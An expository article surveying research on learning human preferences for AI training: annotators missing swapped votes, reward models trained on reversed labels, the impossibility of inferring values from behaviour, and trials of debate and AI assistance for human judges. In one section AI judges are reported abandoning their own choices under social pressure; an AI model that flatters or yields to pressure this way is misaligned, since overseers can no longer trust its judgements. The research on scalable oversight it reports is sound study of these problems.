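In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped, using the kind of judgement that trains AI systems. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Right after four of the comparisons, Wu showed workers the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

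One worker had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When that answer was swapped for one claiming that Lucifer *was* a planet, the worker praised the replacement as specific and accurate.

This result does not show that 91% of the votes were arbitrary. The workers saw only one answer when they wrote their justification, with no label to show whether it had been on the left or the right. To catch the swap, they had to remember the wording of an unfamiliar text, and someone can have a reason to prefer a text without remembering its wording. Some may also have noticed something odd and not bothered to complain. Nine people never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

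The justifications support the same conclusion. Of these, 34.5% matched the worker's original answer, 21% matched the swapped-in one, 35.5% were too vague to match to either, and the remaining 9% were the objections. Among the justifications that could be matched to an answer, 62% matched the original. Language models did most of this sorting, with some checking by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

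Ordinary annotation platforms also record a vote when the annotator clicks and don't swap it afterwards, so the 91% is not an error rate for training data. But it does suggest that developers can't verify votes by asking annotators to justify them later, since many people will defend a vote they never cast.

### AI judges in place of people

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. Wu then told it calmly that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%.

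The models had an advantage over the human workers because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give their original choice without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu described the model's choice correctly but told the model that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of switching was 91%. Developers can avoid this effect by not arguing with AI judges, but a choice that a model abandons so easily is little more stable than a human one.

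### How much wrong votes matter

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the votes. One reward model had 86 million parameters and the other had 2 billion. Accuracy is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, and the margin is how much higher that score is on average. Reversing about 16% of the votes halved the smaller model's margin, and reversing about 33% halved the larger one's. (The original votes already contained errors, perhaps 10–15% by Wu's estimate, so the total error was higher than this.) Accuracy barely moved until the votes were close to random:

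| Votes reversed | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The logistic formula explains why. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β is 1, A gets 73% of the votes. Reversing 30% of the votes at random cuts A's share to 59%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.37. The gap has shrunk by almost two thirds, but A is still ahead, so accuracy is unchanged. A loses its lead only when half of the votes are reversed.

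A smaller margin can be harmless, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. Wu therefore tested the reward models by using them to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and for each prompt, each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the unaltered votes then scored these selections. Their advantage over a random answer shrank as the share of reversed votes rose, and vanished at 50%. Yet the reward models trained on partly reversed votes gave their own selections higher scores as the number of available answers grew, so a developer monitoring only those scores would not have detected the problem.

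Which votes were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of votes on the clearest comparisons, the reward signal largely survived, but reversing the 30% on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because judges are most likely to err on close comparisons. But annotators with no preference between two answers would vote for each about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every vote on the closest comparisons. The result is therefore better evidence about a bias that many annotators share on close comparisons than about indecision.

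### Asking the same question again

A more direct way to measure stability is to repeat a question and see whether the answer changes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose between kidney patients, as Cousins and colleagues did. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

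People were less consistent in their own answers on questions where they disagreed with each other. On three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time or more, compared with 86–88% on three that divided the group. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of people changed their verdict when asked again.

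These figures imply that a person would give the same answer on two occasions about 98% of the time for the easy kidney comparisons and roughly 80% of the time for the divisive ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people comparing AI answers made the same choice twice 68% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. Judgements of AI answers may therefore be less stable than difficult moral choices, but the sample in that paper was too small for us to be confident of this.

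In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the considerations conflicted. People who took more facts into account were less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were modestly less consistent. A developer therefore can't assume that slow answers are reliable, since people may be slow because they are torn.

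Some people relied on fewer and fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers can't tell which from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons as well. Developers would need to treat those reasons with caution, given what Nisbett and Wilson found.

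The instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The true range is probably wider, because they analysed only people who passed the attention checks and came back for at least three sessions.

Repeating a question can't show whether a preference exists apart from that question. Someone may always choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet always ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Their answer to each question is stable, but the two answers contradict each other. To detect this, a developer has to ask about the preference in more than one way.

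### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators who are each perfectly consistent might still disagree with each other. The workers in Wu's study matched the votes already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators' preferences diverged on over 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than random error.

Some disagreement is error. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and explained their labels. They then reviewed their own labels and each other's. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once people had rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after they had also reviewed one another's. The first rise is better evidence of error than the second,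 because people were withdrawing answers they no longer accepted, whereas removing labels that colleagues reject is almost bound to increase agreement.

The remaining disagreement isn't easy to predict from who the annotators are. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in labels to how particular people respond to particular items, more than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Recruiting a balanced mix of annotators would not remove these differences. A developer who averages the votes may get a preference that appears stable but that few of the annotators hold.

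### Which judgements look stable

People's judgements look most stable when one option is better on almost everything they care about, as in the easy kidney comparisons. A stray vote on such a question is probably a mistake, so it makes sense to correct it. Strong opinions on particular moral issues also seem fairly stable, though less stable than the people who hold them might expect.

People seem more likely to form judgements on the spot when the options are nearly equal, when important considerations conflict, or when the form of the question draws attention to one feature over another. Even then, their judgements are rarely arbitrary. People gave their usual answer to the divisive kidney questions far more often than chance would predict. They seem to have had real leanings, such as favouring patients with dependents, but no fixed rule for weighing dependents against years of life.

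The parent would presumably choose the correct dose every time after seeing the dosing table. A developer could check whether the parent also has a settled preference for warmth by repeating the comparison a week later, with both doses correct and the answers in the opposite order, and by asking for a separate rating of each answer on another occasion. If the results agree, there is a preference to learn. If they don't, the developer has no good reason to treat one result as the true preference and the others as errors. Running these checks on every comparison would be expensive, but even a small sample would show which kinds of question get stable answers.

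## Can behaviour alone separate what people value from their mistakes?

Someone who behaves consistently may be making the same mistake every time. Suppose a smoker never smokes at home and always smokes at the bar. One friend thinks the smoker wants to quit but gives in to temptation at the bar. Another thinks the smoker wants to smoke everywhere but is too timid to do it at home. Both friends predict the same behaviour, so watching the smoker for longer won't settle their disagreement.

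An AI assistant that does the smoker's shopping needs to know which friend is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the assistant can't learn this from behaviour without further assumptions. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how good it is by the person's own standards. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. The result is a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

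p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up yet, so any difficulty in finding R doesn't come from a shortage of data.

The smoker has two situations, home and the bar, and two actions, refraining and smoking. The smoker's policy is to refrain at home and smoke at the bar. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces this policy is a possible explanation. The table gives five. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, because anyone can build them from the policy without understanding the person. The last two are the friends' explanations.

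| Explanation | Planner | Rewards at home (refrain, smoke) | Rewards at the bar (refrain, smoke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Refrains at home and smokes at the bar, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Temptation | Picks the higher reward at home, always smokes at the bar | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
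| Timidity | Picks the lower reward at home, always smokes at the bar | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

All five explanations produce the same policy, but they would lead an AI to act very differently. It should offer cigarettes only at the bar under the greedy explanation, only at home under the anti-greedy one, never under temptation, and always under timidity. The indifferent explanation gives it no reason to do anything.

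The indifferent planner is also enough to prove the theorem. It ignores the rewards, so it produces the smoker's policy with any reward function, not only one that is all zeros. Every reward function is therefore compatible with the behaviour.

Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that even an observer who knows the planner can't fully determine the reward function from behaviour. Suppose people received a bonus for entering each room of a building and repaid it on leaving. Their best route would stay the same, so an observer couldn't tell whether the bonuses existed. This rarely matters, because an AI that got the bonuses wrong would still choose the right route. Watching a person in many environments can also reduce some kinds of ambiguity, but that doesn't help when the planner is unknown.

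### The regret bound

Regret is the reward an AI could have obtained for a person minus the reward it did obtain. Suppose the shopping assistant buys cigarettes with probability q. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant takes an option worth −1 and the alternative was worth 1. The expected regret is then 2q if buying is the bad option and 2(1 − q) if not buying is the bad option. These add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1, half of the worst possible regret.

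Armstrong and Mindermann give the general form, in which π is now the AI's own policy:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a similar proof for personal records. If two people with different preferences would leave identical records, any method that uses only the records will choose wrongly for one of them at least half of the time, however long the records are.

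These are worst cases, and they don't show that the harmful reward function is likely. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound for AI systems that receive corrupted reward signals, and considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The angels can be rejected for simplicity's sake, but an engineer who believed in them would still make all the right predictions. A mistake about preferences, however, has practical consequences. A comment on the post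 points out that one AI might conclude that people drink coffee by mistake, while another might conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The usual way of turning this length into a probability halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit.

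An explanation of a person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, and it has to contain the policy because running the planner on the reward function produces it. If the shortest program for the policy takes 1,000 bits and the instruction to run a planner takes 10, no explanation can be shorter than 990 bits. The greedy explanation needs only the policy, an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. If those two instructions take 30 bits together, the greedy explanation takes 1,030 bits, at most 40 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

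A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who was most susceptible. If the sensible explanation took 1,200 bits, it would start out 2¹⁷⁰ times less probable than the greedy one. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so no observation could change that ratio.

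Even an observer who rules out the three degenerate explanations can't identify a person's values from behaviour alone. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function turns any sensible explanation into one with the opposite values, as with temptation and timidity in the table. The reversal adds only a few bits to the explanation, so the observer can't use simplicity to tell whether the smoker wants to smoke or to quit.

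Parts of this argument are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching between two languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign can be written as short programs. They rely on intuition to decide how short these programs must be.

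They also can't prove that sensible explanations are longer, because a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve much of the original problem. They offer the claim as a conjecture, supported by the observation that people disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures, and that philosophers and economists have found no simple rule. The same NeurIPS reviewer thought the conclusion probably correct but wanted more rigorous support. The reversal of signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest of all, its opposite would be almost as short.

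Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but would still allow mixtures of them.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, developers don't consider every possible planner. They assume one, usually some version of the logistic formula, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a wrong model does no harm. Let f be the behaviour that the developer's model predicts for each reward function, and g the behaviour that people really produce. With unlimited data, the developer learns a reward function R′ for which

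f(R′) = g(R),

where R is the true reward function. The wrong model is harmless if R′ and R rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens only when people behave exactly as the model would with a different reward function that gives the same ranking.

Using the wrong β changes the size of the learned rewards but not their order. Assuming that the customer at the doughnut shop chose rationally does reverse the order, because it ranks the doughnut above the health benefit, which the customer actually values more.

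*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises one result of this analysis: a developer who uses the logistic formula can rely on learning which policies are best only if people take the best action more often than any other. With two options, this is the same 50% threshold that applies to majority voting. If the smoker wants to quit, the behaviour at the bar falls below that threshold.

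Skalse and Abate's test is all or nothing, so it doesn't show whether a small modelling error leads to a small mistake or a large one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that either can happen. They proved that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a model can match people's real behaviour arbitrarily closely and still lead to inferred rewards whose squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

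The proof depends on a person whose biases exactly match the developer's data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. Suppose a developer has recorded a driver turning the wheel by exactly 3.127 degrees. A driver with quite different values might be especially likely to turn it by exactly that amount, and by each of the other recorded amounts. These peaks in probability can be so narrow that they hardly affect the driver's behaviour overall. But the developer's data contain only those turns, so the standard method of inference gets the driver's values badly wrong.

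They also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and modelled behaviour.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number c reflects how quickly the observed behaviour becomes less likely as the assumed rewards move away from the best fit. If c is 0.5 and the average gap is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the average gap halves this limit.

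The result requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments with simulated biases, and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small modelling errors did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

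This supports the effort to improve models of people, but it doesn't solve the smoker's case. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify a single best reward function. The gap in their formula is also between people's real behaviour and what the model predicts from their true rewards, which the developer doesn't know. The greedy model predicts everything the smoker does from the rewards it inferred, but it would predict no smoking from the rewards of someone who wants to quit. A good fit to behaviour therefore doesn't show that the gap is small. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that the wrong model can do harm even when people's biases are quite ordinary.

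### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake. It can't get these from observing behaviour. People must rely on such assumptions too, because the theorem applies to any observer. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they probably share many of these assumptions.

Two assumptions would be enough to separate values from mistakes for a smoker who refrains at home but smokes at the bar. If smoking is worth the same everywhere and the smoker chooses well at home, then refraining is better in both places, and smoking at the bar is a mistake. But if the smoker instead chooses well at the bar, then refraining at home is the mistake. The behaviour fits either assumption about where the smoker chooses well, so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds.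 Evans and colleagues made such a choice when they counted giving in to temptation as an error, and so did Shah and colleagues when they assumed that people plan nearly optimally.

Some of these assumptions are quite reasonable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the work of AI researchers with that of economists, who have long inferred preferences from choices and also find that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. It describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Treating travellers' choices as nearly rational makes sense because most travellers probably do choose routes that suit them fairly well, but the same assumption would be much riskier for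 smoking.

A developer could instead ask the smoker. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* acknowledges that reliable statements of preference can distinguish between people whose records are identical. But saying "I want to quit" is also behaviour, and one person might mean it while another says it out of politeness. The developer therefore has to assume that the statement is sincere and well informed. That is usually a better starting point than assuming that every cigarette is a rational choice, but it is still normative.

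An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which signals represent winning, which again requires assumptions about how to interpret them.

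### Examples with known rewards

A developer can avoid choosing a planner by collecting behaviour from people whose rewards are already known. Schwarzer and colleagues train one neural network to summarise a person's behaviour and another to predict, from that summary, how much reward each situation gives. They adjust both networks to bring the predictions closer to the known rewards. The networks don't need to represent why people behave as they do, so the method can also use gestures and failed attempts. On Shah and colleagues' test with simulated people, the method came close to the highest possible score.

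With enough data and a few standard assumptions, the method makes the best predictions that the behaviour allows, but these can still be uncertain. Suppose 100 people in the training data behave like the smoker, and the developer knows that 70 of them want to quit. The best prediction for another such person is a 70% chance of wanting to quit, which will be wrong for many individuals.

Schwarzer and colleagues accept the impossibility theorem and get around it by using information that behaviour doesn't contain. Their method depends on people behaving the same way in training and in use. In a computer game, researchers can tell players what the rewards are, but players may make different errors when pursuing points than when pursuing their own goals. For questions such as whether the smoker wants to quit, whoever supplies the correct answers for the training data must decide what counts as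 a mistake.

### Acting well under every possible reward

An AI can also act cautiously without deciding which reward function is correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that the AI consider every reward function that fits the evidence, find the worst result each option could have, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The table applies this rule to the smoker, with made-up losses.

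| Assistant's action | Loss if the smoker wants to smoke | Loss if the smoker wants to quit | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys cigarettes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Throws cigarettes away | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mentions quitting and leaves the choice open | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant mentions quitting because this limits the loss to 3, the smallest worst-case loss of any option. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence. A developer who can't accept a loss of 3 has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

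This is a sensible way to act, but it has to start from a limited set of possible reward functions. The sets Lazzati and Metelli describe all come from assumptions about people, for example that they choose optimally, fall short of that by at most a fixed amount, or follow the logistic formula. If the planner could be anything, every reward function would remain possible. The regret bound would then apply in full, and even the most cautious option could lead to half of the worst possible regret.

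*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect people to narrow down the possible reward functions. The developer specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. The method then rules out any reward function under which someone would exceed their limit. Each new person can only reduce the number of possible reward functions, and the group can sometimes reveal the right ones even if nobody in it is close to optimal.

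The declared limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. To know how far the smoker falls short, a developer would already have to know what the smoker wants. If the developer set the limit at zero, the method would imply that smoking at the bar was not a mistake. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward function, and very loose limits may leave too many possibilities for the method to be useful.

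### Watching people learn

People often discover what they like by trying things. Someone new to a film service might watch several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from such choices without seeing how much the person enjoys each one.

They first considered a no-regret learner, whose average loss from choosing something other than the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who always assumes that the learner's latest choice is the best one will do almost as well as the learner. But the observer can't generally learn how good the other options are. If someone watches a thriller every night, they might find all other genres worthless or just as good as thrillers, and the observer couldn't tell which. This matters if a streaming service runs out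 of thrillers and has to recommend something else.

The observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing the other genres occasionally and settles into the logistic pattern. If p(a) is the share of the time that the person chooses option a, the observer can estimate its reward as

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options).

Suppose someone chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, on a scale where they average zero. The person's early experiments distort these estimates, but the distortion shrinks as they learn and make more choices.

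These are mathematical results, not experiments with people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the logistic pattern doesn't capture bounded rationality, since a person would have to estimate the rewards perfectly to follow it exactly. The method also assumes that people's choices come to reflect what is good for them by their own standards. This is plausible for films, but someone who tries a cigarette, has another a week later and ends up smoking every day could look just like someone discovering a favourite genre, so the observer needs a normative assumption to tell addiction from learning.

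## Do debate and AI assistance make human judges more accurate?

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a smoker's habit is a mistake, but a pharmacist can check whether a parent voted for the wrong dose of fever medicine. Researchers who test ways of helping judges therefore use questions with known answers, and count how many of them people get right with and without help. This means we learn more from their results about mistakes like the parent's than about preferences such as the liking for warmth.

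The best-known way to help human judges is debate between two AI systems. Irving and Askell left open whether ordinary people judge well enough to benefit from it.

### Why the early trials disagreed

The first debates were between people. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. They proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its meaning in response. AISI notes that more recent trials with people have not used cross-examination, and that nobody can fully copy a human debater's earlier state of mind.

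*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises later trials, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same set-up. Debate helped their judges too, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that, when no text was hidden from them, debate was not consistently better than having them answer directly.

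What the judges lacked is part of the explanation. When a judge can't see a text, two debaters can supply the missing information by quoting from it. A judge who has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well needs a different kind of help, and there is weaker evidence that debate provides it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study with AI judges, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

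The trials also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no debate. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random. Because the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that when people played the adviser, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

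An ordinary AI system is wrong less than half of the time. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. A form of debate that brought judges to 70% would compare well with consultancy, but the judges would have been more accurate if they had always believed the AI.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong prior beliefs. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. In both types of session, judges could ask questions and the AI systems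 could cite reference sources.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate had its largest advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges, at 15.2 percentage points. Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points, but the advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The sceptics' equal gain from debate is encouraging because Irving and Askell feared that debate might mislead judges like them. However, nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judges' beliefs.

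In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser could easily change people's minds. It persuaded people who had started out wrong 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, and people who had started out right 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

These sessions can also be used to estimate how people would do with a more reliable adviser. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions in which the adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37% of the others. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would be

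0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%.

This is slightly higher than the 70% the judges achieved with debate, and lower than the 75% they would get by believing everything the adviser told them. The trial is therefore good evidence that debate is safer than a single adviser that is often wrong, but it doesn't show that debate would improve on an adviser that is usually right.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

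Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 507 people, on topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. The debaters and advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o. They had more information about the topics than the judges did, but no hidden text.

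| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half of the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started at only 41.3% accuracy on questions with two possible answers, so random guessing would also have improved its score. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The result is more convincing when it includes people who read a debate before joining a group discussion. Combined accuracy after the debate was 61.3%.

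The trial also tested some of AISI's other suggestions for helping judges. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so their confidence was informative. But weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only about two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority did. Letting people talk to each other after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

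Developers who replace human judges with AI judges can't assume the same benefits. When AI judges read these debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. Another weakness of the trial is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them.

### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

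In practice, people who check an AI system's work often have already seen its answer and know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, beginning with an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022). In that experiment, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could get good answers from an unreliable AI by questioning it.

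Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual questions. People who ended up with the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and people who didn't question the model at all did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one catches an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions. If the person answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. The advantage over the model alone shrinks as models improve, and disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

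The number of turns is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two trials of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73%.

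In the main trial, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

After about 16 hours of research each, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. Experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

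On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is reasonable up to a point, because failing to find an error is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

Suppose that a search exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should become

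0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79% confident.

But the search would also expose one in five of the wrong answers, and confidence in those would drop to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. In the trial it rose, which suggests that people overestimated how likely their research was to find a mistake. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The research still helped somewhat, since people's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

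Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which people using a method such as debate did better than people who simply consulted a leading AI model that gave its best answer. Their own trials tested only simple kinds of help and did not include multi-round debate.

### Help with checking facts

An AI assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Bridgers (2024) described this danger in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about fact-checking. Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they might be right 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their average accuracy rises to 80%, but they miss most of the assistant's errors.

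In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI judgments of whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

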